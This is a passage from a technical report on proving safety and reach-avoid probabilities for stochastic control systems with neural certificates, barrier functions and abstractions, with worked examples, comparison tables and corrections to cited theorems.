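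The largest v that satisfies the condition is the average of λᵏ over runs that safely reach the goal at step k, counting zero for all other runs. Discounting lowers this value by at most (1 − λ) times the mean length of a run. In the running example, runs last at most about 15 steps on average, so λ = 0.9999 lowers it by no more than 0.0015.

The experiments compare which conditions a solver can satisfy at given values of p. On a polynomial system with uniform noise, the discounted condition and the one with an added bounded function proved success probabilities of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.65 as the polynomial degree rose from 8 to 16, while the restrictive two-function condition failed each time. On a linear system with p = 0.8, certificates with two hidden layers of four neurons succeeded only under the discounted condition, its variant and the condition with the added bounded function. With eight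 neurons per layer, all but the restrictive condition worked. (For two examples the paper prints λ = 0.0009. That would cap every provable probability at 0.0009, so it is presumably a misprint.)

None of these tests includes Gaussian noise or a neural controller, and the highest p is 0.90. They show which conditions are easier to satisfy but provide little evidence about proving that failures are rare.

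### When a certificate must exist

If the search for a certificate fails, the system may be unsafe, or the condition may only be too strict. A condition is complete if a certificate satisfying it exists whenever the property holds.

For safety over an infinite horizon, the barrier condition with c = 0 is complete. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) state this standard result for Markov chains on any state space. If the system stays safe forever with probability at least p, some non-negative function satisfies the conditions and has an initial value of at most 1 − p. This function gives the probability of ever becoming unsafe from each state. Under Gaussian noise with a bounded safe set, it equals 1 everywhere, so the theorem still holds but provides no useful safety guarantee.

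To handle a finite horizon of T steps, we can add a step counter to the state and end the run at step T. The probability of failing in the remaining steps is then an exact certificate with c = 0, and robust value iteration computes an upper bound on this probability.

The additive bound, whose B does not depend on time, can also be much tighter than in the examples above. Let m(x) be the mean number of steps before the loop leaves the safe set from x, and M its largest value. Since m(x) = 1 + E[m(x′)] at safe states, the expected value of B(x) = 1 − m(x)/M grows by exactly 1/M per step. In the running example, the per-step limits from the linear loop imply that m(0) is at least 33,500, so c = 1/M is at most 30 in a million, less than a tenth of the exponential's 320. B(0) should be close to zero, because 0 is nearly the best starting state. The bounds in the table are therefore weak because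 of the functions chosen, not the theorem. But finding m exactly requires solving an integral equation over the transition kernel, which is about as hard as computing the failure probability itself.

For reach-avoid requirements, Cao and colleagues report that the discounted condition and the one with an added bounded function are complete for a single initial state when p is strictly below the true probability. They write that it is an open question whether one discounted certificate can always serve a whole set of initial states. One certificate is enough when the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded, because the mean length of a run then has the same upper bound for all starting states, so a λ close enough to 1 works for all of them.

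Certificates that decrease by ε per step can prove that a system reaches its goal only if the expected time to reach it is finite. Abate and Ichtchenko give the example of a gambler who bets one dollar on each toss of a fair coin until in debt. The gambler is certain to end up in debt, but the expected time until then is infinite, so no such certificate can prove that it will happen.

Their main result concerns requirements over an infinite time horizon, such as visiting a charging station again and again. They split any such requirement into proofs of safety and proofs that the system almost surely reaches certain regions. A suitable split always exists, up to an arbitrarily small loss of probability. The certificates they use to prove reachability are known to be complete only for countable state spaces. Completeness remains open for continuous state spaces, which most control loops have.

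## Checking that a learned certificate decreases in expectation

The barrier functions above give weak bounds because of their simple shapes. A neural network can represent many more shapes, and training can adjust it until it satisfies the certificate conditions at thousands of sampled states, but a proof needs the conditions to hold at every state. The hardest condition to check is the expected decrease, because it involves an average of the network's output over all possible disturbances.

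### The learner-verifier loop

Most methods alternate between a learner, which trains the certificate, and a verifier, which tries to prove it correct. In the version by Žikelić and colleagues, reinforcement learning first produces a controller. The learner then trains the certificate V on a grid of states, with a penalty if V is too high at an initial state, is too low at an unsafe state, or does not decrease on average. It estimates the average next value of V from a few random disturbances.

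The verifier checks the same conditions over the whole state space, using guaranteed bounds instead of samples. If a check fails, the states where it failed are added to the learner's training data, and the next round uses a finer grid. The loop ends when every check passes or time runs out. Sampling during training can't produce a false proof because the proof relies only on the verifier's last pass. A timeout doesn't show whether the controller is safe, since the controller may be unsafe, the network too small or the check too coarse.

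The learner usually adjusts the controller as well as the certificate, which matters to anyone who wants to verify an existing controller. Žikelić and colleagues tested the effect of this on controllers trained with only a fifth of the usual reinforcement learning. With the controller held fixed, the loop failed on all three tasks. When the loop could change the controller, it proved reach-avoid probabilities of 96.7 per cent for the two-dimensional system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. The briefly trained controllers may have been unsafe, so the failures don't show that the check is too strict. But the success probabilities given for this method in the previous section are also for controllers that the loop had adjusted.

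### Bounding an average over the noise

At a given state x, the verifier needs an upper limit on E[V(g(x) + w)]. It divides the possible disturbances into cells W₁, W₂, … and uses bound propagation to find an upper limit Mᵢ on V(g(x) + w) for all w in Wᵢ. Then

E[V(g(x) + w)] ≤ Σ P(w in Wᵢ) · Mᵢ.

For the running example (figures are again original calculations), take V(x) = |x|, which is a network with two neurons, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its exact average is known, so we can compare the sum above with it. From x = 0.1, the next state has mean 0.05 and the average of V is 0.0896, so V falls by 0.0104 on average. With noise cells of width 0.1, the sum is 0.137, which is too high to prove any decrease. With cells of width 0.01, it is 0.0946, which is low enough to prove a decrease.

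*Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) replaces the constants Mᵢ with linear functions of w. Averaging a linear function over a cell requires only the cell's probability and the integral of w over the cell, and both have closed forms for Gaussian noise with independent components. In the running example, |0.05 + w| is linear on every cell except the one where 0.05 + w changes sign. With cells of width 0.1, the limit is then 0.0982, so even these coarse cells are enough to prove the decrease.

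The outermost cells are a problem under Gaussian noise because w is unbounded there and V may be too. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) assumes bounded noise. Žikelić and colleagues allow unbounded noise if its components are independent. They replace each component with its cumulative probability, which lies between 0 and 1, but the outermost cells still include unbounded disturbances, so V must be bounded. Their experiments use triangular noise, which is bounded.

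Mathiesen and colleagues restrict the analysis to a bounded state space, which contains the safe set and an unsafe margin around it, and set the barrier to zero outside that space. As printed, this rule is flawed because a disturbance that carries the state from the safe set past the margin lowers the expected barrier value, even though the run has left the safe set. In the running example with a margin of one standard deviation, about 4 per cent of the exits from x = 0.5 would land beyond the margin. A margin of several standard deviations makes the error tiny, and setting the barrier to 1 outside the state space removes it.

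The same repair works for reach-avoid certificates. Badings and colleagues note that V can be capped at 1/(1 − p), the value it must reach on unsafe states. If V takes this value everywhere outside the state space, the tail adds at most its probability times the cap to the expectation. For p = 0.999, noise beyond five standard deviations adds less than 0.0006. For p = 0.999999, it could add 0.57, so the cells would have to extend to about seven standard deviations.

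### From grid points to every state

A limit on the expectation at one state says nothing yet about its neighbours. Žikelić and colleagues cover them with Lipschitz constants. If every state lies within τ of some grid point, it is enough to check at each grid point x that

E[V(g(x) + w)] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V · (L_f(L_π + 1) + 1).

L_V, L_f and L_π are the constants of the certificate, the plant and the controller. Moving from x to a state at most τ away changes the expected decrease by at most τK, so the decrease stays positive.

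In the running example, one can use the closed-loop constant of 0.5 directly, which gives K = 1 × (0.5 + 1) = 1.5. At x = 0.3 the expected decrease is 0.144, so this grid point covers every state within 0.096 of it. At x = 0.1 the expected decrease is only 0.0104, so the point covers states within 0.0069. No grid can verify a decrease between about −0.082 and 0.087, because V grows on average there. At x = 0, where V can only grow, the expected increase is 0.080. The goal set must therefore contain this interval, as the goal from −0.1 to 0.1 does.

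An evenly spaced grid needs 14 points to cover the states from 0.1 to 0.5. Four points, at 0.114, 0.17, 0.31 and 0.5, are enough if each covers as wide an interval as the certificate's expected decrease at that point allows.

Lipschitz constants are hard to compute for neural networks. Žikelić and colleagues multiply the norms of the layers, which ignores any cancellation between neurons. Badings and colleagues improve on this by weighting each neuron by its influence on the next layer. They also write ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2, so that opposite effects can cancel in the linear term z/2. For V = |x|, this second step gives the exact constant, 1, while multiplying the norms gives 2.

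| Constants used in the running example | K | Distance covered at x = 0.1 | Distance covered at x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 8.72 | 0.0011 | 0.016 |
| Improved constants of Badings and colleagues | 4.12 | 0.0025 | 0.034 |
| Exact constants, plant and controller separate | 3.28 | 0.0031 | 0.043 |
| Exact constant of the closed loop | 1.5 | 0.0069 | 0.096 |

Badings and colleagues compute their constants in 0.2 seconds. LipBaB, a tool that searches for the exact constant, took 0.5 seconds to find a first answer, which was 40 per cent larger on average. It usually took more than 100 seconds to find a better one. Speed matters because the loop recomputes the constants in every round.

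The function |x| is easy to check but gives a weak bound. It rises only from 0.3 at the starting state to 0.5 where the unsafe states begin, so it guarantees a success probability of at least 1 − 0.3/0.5, or 40 per cent. The exponential certificate in the previous section guaranteed 99.1 per cent from the same state.

### Regions and linear programs

Mathiesen and colleagues bound the expected growth of B using linear functions instead of Lipschitz constants. They divide the state space into regions and, for each region and noise cell, compute a linear function of x and w that lies above B(g(x) + w). Averaging over the noise leaves a linear function of x. Subtracting a linear lower bound on B(x) gives a linear upper bound on the expected growth, and a linear program finds the largest value of this upper bound over the region. The largest of these values over all safe regions is the constant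 c in the additive bound B(x₀) + cT.

The verifier starts with a few large regions and repeatedly halves those that might still determine the result, splitting each along the dimension that loosens the bounds most. It discards a region once the bounds prove that another region is worse. Training also uses guaranteed bounds, computed over a small box around each sample, to favour networks that the verifier can check.

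The table compares the result with sum-of-squares polynomials. All the neural barriers have three hidden layers of 128 neurons.

| System | Best polynomial barrier | Neural barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 dimensions | 0.99976 (degree 15) | 0.99997 |
| Polynomial, 2 dimensions | 0.681 (degree 13) | 0.992 |
| Dubins car, 3 dimensions | no useful bound | 0.870 |

These are lower bounds on the probability of staying safe. On the linear system, the neural barrier lowers the proved upper bound on the failure probability from 239 to 31 in a million, but it takes a few hours, while the polynomial barrier takes minutes. The gain is much larger on the other two systems. The table gives no horizon, so the figures are hard to compare with those of other methods.

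### Exact expectations and a solver

If the noise takes only a few values, the expectation is a finite sum and needs no noise cells. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2023) uses this for small probabilistic programs. A symbolic tool writes the expected next value of V as a formula, and the solver Z3 then searches for a state that violates any of the conditions. If Z3 proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data.

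This check is exact, so it avoids the looseness introduced by grids and Lipschitz constants. However, the networks have at most four neurons, and even these can take more than a minute to verify. Gaussian noise would be a further obstacle, because the average of a ReLU under a Gaussian contains an exponential and the normal distribution function, while the solver's formulas are built from polynomials.

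Abate and colleagues compared their neural certificates with linear ones on 17 programs. The neural certificates gave bounds on four programs for which no linear certificate worked, and clearly better bounds on six others. On the remaining seven, their bounds were slightly worse. In one program, a robot moves along a road beside a cliff, and the neural certificates lowered the bound on the probability that it goes over the edge from 0.45 to between 0.055 and 0.059.

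In another program, such bounds can still be far from the true probability. A robot starts at position 10 and, with equal probability, moves 2 to the left or 1 to the right. It fails if it passes 100 before it drops below 0. The linear certificate proves a failure probability of at most 0.099, and a network with three neurons lowers this to 0.027. A short calculation, original to this report, gives a bound of about 10⁻¹⁹. The function r^(x − 101), where r = 1.618… is the golden ratio, stays constant in expectation because (r⁻² + r)/2 = 1. It equals 1 at position 101, the first unsafe position, so its starting value, r⁻⁹¹, bounds the failure probability. A convex function with three straight pieces cannot closely approximate this exponential, although the exponential's logarithm is linear.

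### Logarithmic certificates

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of a certificate. A function V is a logarithmic certificate if exp(V) satisfies the reach-avoid conditions, so V must be at most 0 on initial states and at least log(1/(1 − p)) on unsafe states. This makes the grid check far less demanding without changing which probabilities are provable in principle.

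Suppose that a certificate for the running example is to prove a success probability of 99.9 per cent from x = 0.3. The ordinary version has to rise from 1 to 1,000 over a distance of 0.2, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 4,995. The logarithm rises from 0 to 6.9, which requires a slope of only 35. For a probability of 99.9999 per cent over the same distance, the figures would be about 5 million and 69. (The running example could not meet that target from 0.3, since it leaves the safe set on the very next step with a probability of 233 in a million.)

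The check at a grid point becomes

log E[exp(V(g(x) + w))] < V(x) − τK.

Moving the state by τ changes V by a limited amount, so it changes exp(V) by a limited percentage. The ordinary check has to allow for the same absolute change everywhere, as large as the change where the certificate is steepest, next to the unsafe states.

Up to a constant, the logarithm of the previous section's exponential barrier is V(x) = 30x², which we cap at 7.5 outside the safe set. At x = 0.3, the ordinary check on exp(V) covers states within 0.000095 of the grid point, and the logarithmic check covers states within 0.016, about 170 times as far. In an example by Badings and colleagues with p = 0.9999, the factor is more than 60. This factor applies to each dimension, so in two dimensions the logarithmic check would reduce the number of grid points by a factor of more than 3,600.

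Their verifier also refines the grid locally. If a condition fails at the grid point itself, the certificate is wrong and the verifier sends the point to the learner. If it fails only because of the safety margin τK, the verifier splits that cell, and splits it more finely when the shortfall is larger. The table shows the highest reach-avoid probability proved for each two-dimensional task, with the average time. A result counts if at least eight of ten runs with different random seeds finished within 30 minutes.

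| Task | Ordinary certificates and constants | Logarithmic certificates | Logarithmic, with improved constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% (699 s) | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | 99% (668 s) | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 80% (721 s) | 99.9999% (218 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 80% (252 s) | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |

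The logarithm accounts for most of the improvement. With better constants alone, the method proved only 90 per cent for the pendulum. In three dimensions, the full method proved 99.9999 per cent for one task but only 99.99 per cent for the other, a planar robot. On a four-dimensional task, it reached 99.99 per cent within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs.

A failure probability of one in a million is among the strongest guarantees for any neural controller in this literature, but the learner may again have altered the controller, and the noise must be bounded. Gaussian noise would first need truncation, which adds little risk in a reach-avoid task because runs are short. The added risk is at most the tail mass multiplied by the mean number of steps per run, which is at most about 15 in the running example. Truncating at five standard deviations therefore adds at most 9 in a million to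 the failure probability, and truncating at six adds at most 0.03 in a million.

### Certificates in continuous time

A model in continuous time describes the state by a stochastic differential equation,

dX = f(X) dt + s(X) dB.

The drift f contains the controller, and B is Brownian motion, whose increments are Gaussian. In one dimension, the average rate at which V(X) changes is

f(x)V′(x) + ½s(x)²V″(x).

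This expression is the generator of the process applied to V, and it replaces the expected change over one step. It depends only on derivatives at x, so the verifier doesn't have to integrate over the noise or handle its tails. The path is also continuous, so it cannot jump over an unsafe margin. However, V must be twice differentiable, which rules out ReLUs.

A continuous counterpart of the running example has drift −0.693x, which halves the state in each unit of time, and constant noise with s = 0.136. For V = x², the generator is 0.0185 − 1.386x², which is negative when |x| is above 0.115. In discrete time, the barrier 4x² also stopped growing at 0.115 on the positive side.

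Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, built the first neural certificates of this kind with a formal proof. They compute the generator as a separate network and bound it over cells with interval arithmetic. These bounds are much looser than those on V, so the verifier often has to split cells. They tested two two-dimensional systems, one of which is a pendulum with a neural controller. Each verification pass took 15 to 21 seconds on average, and training needed about 3 passes for the pendulum and 11 for the other system.

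Neustroev and colleagues also aim to prove that the state stays in the goal set forever after reaching it. Their theory assumes that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium. The pendulum violates this assumption, because a constant noise term acts on its angular velocity. Such noise eventually drives the state out of any bounded set, so the probability that the pendulum stays in the goal set forever is zero. This objection doesn't affect the reach-avoid guarantee.

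*Training with Hard Constraints* combines training with verification. For each cell, bound propagation gives an upper limit on how much V could violate each condition. The training loss is the sum of these limits, so a loss of zero proves that V meets every condition. During training, the program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that meet the conditions by a wide margin. The table compares its results with those of Neustroev and colleagues' method, without the staying requirement. Every certificate proves a reach-avoid probability of 95 per cent. In geometric Brownian motion, the noise is proportional to the state.

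| System | Neustroev and colleagues | *Training with Hard Constraints* |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 dimensions | 49,306 cells, 129 s | 9,227 cells, 423 s |
| Geometric Brownian motion, 2 dimensions | 92,911 cells, 54 s | 607 cells, 14 s |
| The same, 3 dimensions | out of memory | 7,319 cells, 11 min |
| The same, 4 dimensions | not run | 61,228 cells, 71 min |
| The same, 5 dimensions | not run | 342,208 cells, 32 h |

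Adding a fifth dimension multiplied the time by 27, so five is close to the practical limit. The system is also relatively easy, since its noise vanishes at the origin. A harder test involved training a controller and certificate together for the XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, using a three-dimensional model of its change from near-hover to forward flight. This took 23 hours and also reached 95 per cent.

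For ten dimensions, the paper switches to a statistical method that samples up to a million states and solves a linear program for the last layer of V. If the samples are uniform, then with near-certain confidence the conditions hold everywhere except on a set that occupies at most 0.013 per cent of the state space. In ten dimensions, a cube of this volume still has sides 41 per cent as long as those of the whole space. The conditions could fail throughout such a cube, and the state might spend most of its time there, so the resulting figure of 99.9994 per cent is not a sound bound.

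Continuous-time results also assume that the controller reacts at every instant. A digital controller holds the control input constant between measurements, so a guarantee for the differential equation does not automatically apply to it.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning algorithms often train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected future reward from each state. If the only reward is 1 on first entering an unsafe state, this expected reward is the failure probability. Abate and colleagues prove that the failure probability meets their certificate conditions and that no valid certificate is lower at any state. A critic trained on this reward is therefore a natural candidate for a certificate.

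For a loop like the running example, this probability is 1 everywhere over an infinite run, but the discounting that is standard in reinforcement learning avoids the problem. The following derivation is original to this report. Let a failure at step k count as γᵏ, for some γ below 1, and suppose that a non-negative function v is at least 1 on unsafe states and satisfies γE[v(x′)] ≤ v(x) at every safe state. Then γᵏv(xₖ), frozen at the first failure, is a supermartingale. It is at least γᵀ if the run fails within T steps, so by Ville's inequality

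path failure probability over T steps ≤ v(x₀)/γᵀ.

For the running example with γ = 0.99, the per-step limits from the linear loop imply that the exact discounted value at 0 is at most 0.0015. This gives a 100-step bound of 0.0040, compared with 0.033 from the exponential barrier and 0.0057 from the ten-cell interval chain.

A trained critic will satisfy the inequality only up to some error e. Adding e/(1 − γ) to v everywhere restores the inequality. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.00001 adds 0.0027 to the 100-step bound, but an error of 0.01 adds more than 1, which makes a bound on a probability useless. An error as small as 0.00001 is hard to reach by training on simulated runs, because in the running example these runs would contain a failure at most about once every 70,000 steps.

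## How failure bounds grow with the number of steps

A longer run gives the disturbance more chances to push the system out of its safe set, so the true probability of path failure rises with the horizon T. A proved bound usually rises faster because most methods also add their own error at every step.

For the running example, the true probability of failure over 100 steps lies between 0.00072 and 0.0015 (these figures are again original calculations). The upper limit is the sum of the per-step limits from the comparison with a linear loop. The lower limit holds because the running example's state is above 0.5 whenever the linear loop's state is. The linear loop's per-step probabilities of being above 0.5 add up to 0.00073. To correct for double counting, we subtract the probability that the linear loop's state is above 0.5 at both steps, for every pair of steps, which leaves 0.00072.

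### Why the true failure probability tends to one

Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with full rank, meaning that it acts in every direction, and that the safe set is bounded. Pick any direction, and let D be the width of the safe set and s the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. An interval of length D captures the most Gaussian probability when it is centred on the mean. From every safe state, the chance of leaving at the next step is therefore at least

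p = 2Φ(−D/(2s)).

The probability of surviving T steps is then at most (1 − p)ᵀ, which tends to zero as T grows, as in the first section. In the running example, D = 1 and s = 0.1, which gives the value p = 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ used in that section.

This p does not depend on the controller, so training cannot remove it. The control input u = −1.2x, which cancels the state completely, reaches the minimum exactly. The two-neuron controller fails between 13 and 26 times as often in the long run. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) gives a harsher example, where even the best input leaves at least a 30 per cent chance of failure at each step, so the chance of surviving ten steps is below 3 per cent.

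This argument requires a bounded safe set. Otherwise, an unstable system can move away from the unsafe region and never enter it, even under unbounded noise. For example, if x(k+1) = 2x(k) + w(k) starts at 1 with the same noise, and only negative states are unsafe, the probability that it ever fails is below 10⁻⁶⁰. Mathiesen and colleagues remark that a system under unbounded noise eventually enters any unsafe region, which is not true of systems like this one.

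If the safe set is bounded, a useful safety guarantee for all time needs a different kind of noise or a run that ends. Bounded noise is enough if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, as it does in the running example for disturbances within ±0.25. If the disturbance takes values throughout the range ±0.26, however, no such set exists, and by the theorem of Wu and colleagues eventual failure is certain from every state. Failure may take extremely long, since a run from 0 fails only after at least five disturbances in a row close to the limit. The method of Wu and colleagues first computes an invariant set, where the risk stops growing, and then bounds the probability of reaching it safely within a fixed number of steps.

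A failure bound can also hold for any number of steps if the noise vanishes at the target. If the noise in the running example had a standard deviation half the size of the state, the average of x² would at least halve at every step, so 4x² would be a supermartingale. Starting from 0.1, the probability of ever leaving the safe set would be at most 4 per cent. In a reach-avoid task, the run stops at the goal, usually long before the small risks at each step add up to a large one.

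### What each method adds

The table compares the bounds for the running example. The last column gives the longest run for which each method proves a failure probability of at most 1 per cent.

| Method | What grows with the horizon | 10 steps | 100 steps | Longest run at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation at ±0.25 | Chance that some disturbance exceeds the limit | 0.117 | 0.71 | none |
| Barrier 4x² | Permitted growth of the barrier | 0.40 | no information | none |
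| Exponential barrier | Permitted growth of the barrier | 0.0038 | 0.033 | 29 steps |
| Gaussian mixture, total variation, cells of 0.01 | Accumulated approximation error | 0.09 | 0.99 | 2 steps |
| Gaussian mixture, Wasserstein distance, cells of 0.01 | Sum of per-step bounds | 0.014 | 0.14 | 7 steps |
| Set erosion | Sum of per-step bounds | 0.0017 | 0.017 | 58 steps |
| Interval Markov chain, ten cells | Worst-case choice within the intervals, repeated | 0.00049 | 0.0057 | about 170 steps |
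| ProbStars | Number of sets | exact, 512 sets | exact, over 10²⁹ sets | set by computing power |
| Comparison with a linear loop | Sum of per-step limits | 0.00015 | 0.0015 | about 670 steps |

Failure bounds from truncation follow a geometric law and those from barriers an additive one, but the two are nearly the same while the bound is small. The increase per step matters much more, ranging from 0.04 for the quadratic barrier to 0.000015 for the comparison with a linear loop.

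Finer cells slow the growth of the bound per step for both mixtures and interval chains. The total variation bound grows in proportion to the cell width, so a 1 per cent guarantee needs about 10,000 cells for 100 steps and 100,000 for 1,000 steps. The interval chain needs far fewer. With 100 cells instead of ten, its bound would grow by roughly 10 in a million per step and reach 1 per cent after about 1,000 steps. Using even more cells would reduce the growth only slightly, because most of what remains is the true risk.

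The geometric law also appears when the noise distribution is unknown. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, look for a set of states that none of M sampled disturbances can drive the system out of. If they find one, the system stays in it for T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. This holds with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

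M ≥ (2/ε)(log(1/δ) + m),

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the barrier. The number of samples therefore has to grow with the horizon. With ten coefficients and δ = 10⁻⁶, a 1 per cent guarantee takes about 480,000 samples for 100 steps and ten times as many for 1,000.

Finding such a set also gets harder with every sample. About one disturbance in 160 in the running example is above 0.25, and no subset of the safe set can withstand such a disturbance at every step, so with hundreds of thousands of samples the method would certify nothing. It assumes bounded noise in any case. The same paper has a version based on expected values, which leads to the additive law and doesn't require the set to withstand every sample. For general nonlinear systems, however, its guarantee covers only one step.

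### Growth conditions that depend on the state

The additive barrier bound allows B to grow by the same amount c wherever the state is. Santoyo and colleagues use a condition due to Kushner that takes account of the present value of B:

E[B(x′)] ≤ aB(x) + b at every safe state x,

where x′ is the next state, a is above 0 and at most 1, and b is at least 0 and below 1. As before, B is non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on unsafe states. In this notation, the path failure probability over T steps is at most

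- aᵀB(x₀) + b(1 + a + … + aᵀ⁻¹) if a + b ≥ 1,
- 1 − (1 − B(x₀))(1 − b)ᵀ if a + b < 1.

Setting a = 1 gives the additive bound. To prove both formulas, we cap B at 1 and freeze the state when it becomes unsafe. The capped B then stays at 1 after a failure, so its average at step T is at least the failure probability. If a + b ≥ 1, the growth condition also holds at the frozen value, because 1 ≤ a + b, and applying it T times gives the upper formula. If a + b < 1, then a < 1 − b, so the average of 1 − B after each step is at least 1 − b times its current value. This also holds at the frozen value, where 1 − B is zero, and applying it T times gives the lower formula.

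For B = 4x² in the running example, a = 0.25 and b = 0.04. The bound is 0.34 for ten steps, compared with 0.40 from the additive law. It rises to 0.98 for 100 steps. The improvement is small when failures are rare. With the exponential barrier it is negligible at ten steps, and at 1,000 steps the bound falls only from 0.32 to 0.28. Santoyo and colleagues prove that their bounds are never worse than the additive one and report the largest improvements at high noise levels.

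The lower formula does not include the loop's strong contraction, a = 0.25. Contraction does limit the per-step failure probability, since without freezing the average of B does not exceed 0.04/(1 − 0.25), or 5.3 per cent, however long the loop runs. But it can't undo a failure that has already happened. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) obtains a similar formula in continuous time, with e^(−bT) in place of (1 − b)ᵀ.

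*Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (Xue, 2024) also allows a to be above 1, which helps with unstable systems. With the controller in the running example switched off, the plant is x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + w(k). The additive law with B = 4x² needs c = 0.48 to cover the growth near the edge of the safe set, so it gives no information beyond two steps. With a = 1.44 and b = 0.04, the bound is 0.18 after three steps and 0.72 after six.

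Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, trace part of the remaining looseness to the conditions on unsafe states. In dynamic programming terms, the upper formula has to be a valid bound on the failure probability for every number of remaining steps. On an unsafe state that probability is 1, so the requirement is

aᵀB(x) + b(1 + a + … + aᵀ⁻¹) ≥ 1, together with B(x) ≥ 1.

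If both hold, the upper formula is valid even when a + b < 1. A barrier can meet the requirement by taking larger values on unsafe states, and contraction then improves the bound.

In the running example, we can keep B = 4x² on the safe set and set B = 31 outside it. The growth condition then holds with a = 0.7 and b just above 0.04, and the ten-step bound falls from 0.34 to 0.13. For 100 steps, setting B = 110 outside the safe set, with a = 0.943, lowers the bound from 0.98 to 0.70. The outside value cannot be arbitrarily large, because near the edge of the safe set the chance of landing outside adds to the expected value of B.

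### Barriers that change with time

Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, use a separate barrier B(x, i) for each number i of remaining steps. Each must be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on unsafe states, and at safe states it must satisfy

E[B(x′, i − 1)] ≤ B(x, i) + βᵢ.

The path failure probability is then at most B(x₀, T) + β₁ + … + β_T. The proof uses induction on i, as it does for interval Markov chains. If the dynamics and barriers are polynomial, the search remains a convex sum-of-squares program.

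This form suits moving obstacles because the unsafe set can differ from step to step. One barrier could instead cover an enlarged system whose state includes the obstacles' positions, but the extra dimensions make the search much harder. The printed theorem matches obstacle positions to the steps remaining instead of the time elapsed, which would run the obstacles' motion backwards. Reversing the index corrects this. In tests on nonlinear systems with moving obstacles, Mazouz and colleagues report tighter bounds and better scaling than an earlier method that interpolates between barriers.

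Letting the barrier change with time doesn't help if its shape is too simple. In the running example, the best time-varying barriers of the form aᵢx² + bᵢ give 1 − 0.96ᵀ, the same bound as the state-dependent condition. The ideal B(x, i) is the true probability of failing within i steps, which a quadratic approximates poorly. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) treats both barriers and finite abstractions, such as interval Markov chains, as approximations to this dynamic programming solution. Abstractions can approach it as the cells shrink, but this takes more computation.

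### Bounds from both sides

An upper bound on the failure probability can grow faster than the probability itself, so a lower bound is needed to show how much of the growth is real. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, train neural barrier functions to give both bounds for systems with neural controllers. In their model, noise corrupts the controller's reading of the state, and the state space is compact.

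The tool UniQQ first tries to prove that the probability of failure is zero. If it can't, it looks for upper and lower bounds on the probability of staying safe forever. If the lower bound is too low to be useful, it looks for bounds over a finite horizon of T steps, with one pair that changes linearly in T and another that changes exponentially.

Several of the printed theorems need correction. For example, the exponential lower bound on safety uses the formula aᵀB(x₀) + b(1 + a + … + aᵀ⁻¹) for the failure probability, but doesn't require a + b ≥ 1. Suppose a system fails with probability 0.1 at each step, whatever its state, and let B be 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere. With b = 0.1 and a close to zero, the formula limits the failure probability to about 0.1 over any horizon, but the true probability is 0.19 after two steps.

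The linear upper bound on the probability of safety fails on the same system over long horizons. After 20 steps the bound is practically zero, but the true probability is 0.12. For the infinite horizon, no function B can satisfy the printed conditions for the upper bound. One condition requires B at safe states to be at most γ < 1 times its expected value at the next step, which keeps B at safe states below its largest value on unsafe states. Another requires B to be higher at initial states than at any unsafe state. The bound is sound if this second condition is dropped.

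The experiments cover a pendulum, a cart with a pole and two standard control benchmarks, all with uniform noise. Zhi and colleagues compare the bounds with 10,000 simulated runs from each of 10,000 initial states, and the bounds enclose the simulated results throughout. The plotted bounds are averages over the initial states, so they give little information about the worst one. Adding a training loss term that moves the bounds towards simulated safety rates improved the lower bounds by 47.5 per cent on average and the upper bounds by 31.7 per cent.

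They also test a multi-step version, in which B may grow by up to c in a single step but must not grow on average over k steps. With k = 2, they proved almost-sure safety in two cases where the ordinary condition failed, and training took about 25 per cent less time. The resulting probability bounds were looser, which is to be expected because the condition controls only every k-th state and the proof has to add up the risks of k interleaved sequences. For 4x² in the running example, an additive bound built on two-step growth would rise by 0.05 per step instead of 0.04.

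Xue's 2024 paper contains a sound lower bound on the failure probability that also grows with T. Suppose that a function v never exceeds M and grows by at least c > 0 on average from every safe state. The system can then spend at most (M − v(x₀))/c steps in the safe set on average, so

P(safe for T steps) ≤ (M − v(x₀))/(c(T + 1)).

The limit M is a problem when the state space is unbounded, because every nonconstant polynomial is unbounded there. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) removes the limit by reversing the inequalities in the conditions of Chen and colleagues. The bound (1 − p)ᵀ is the special case in which v is 1 on unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, with a = 1 − p and b = p.

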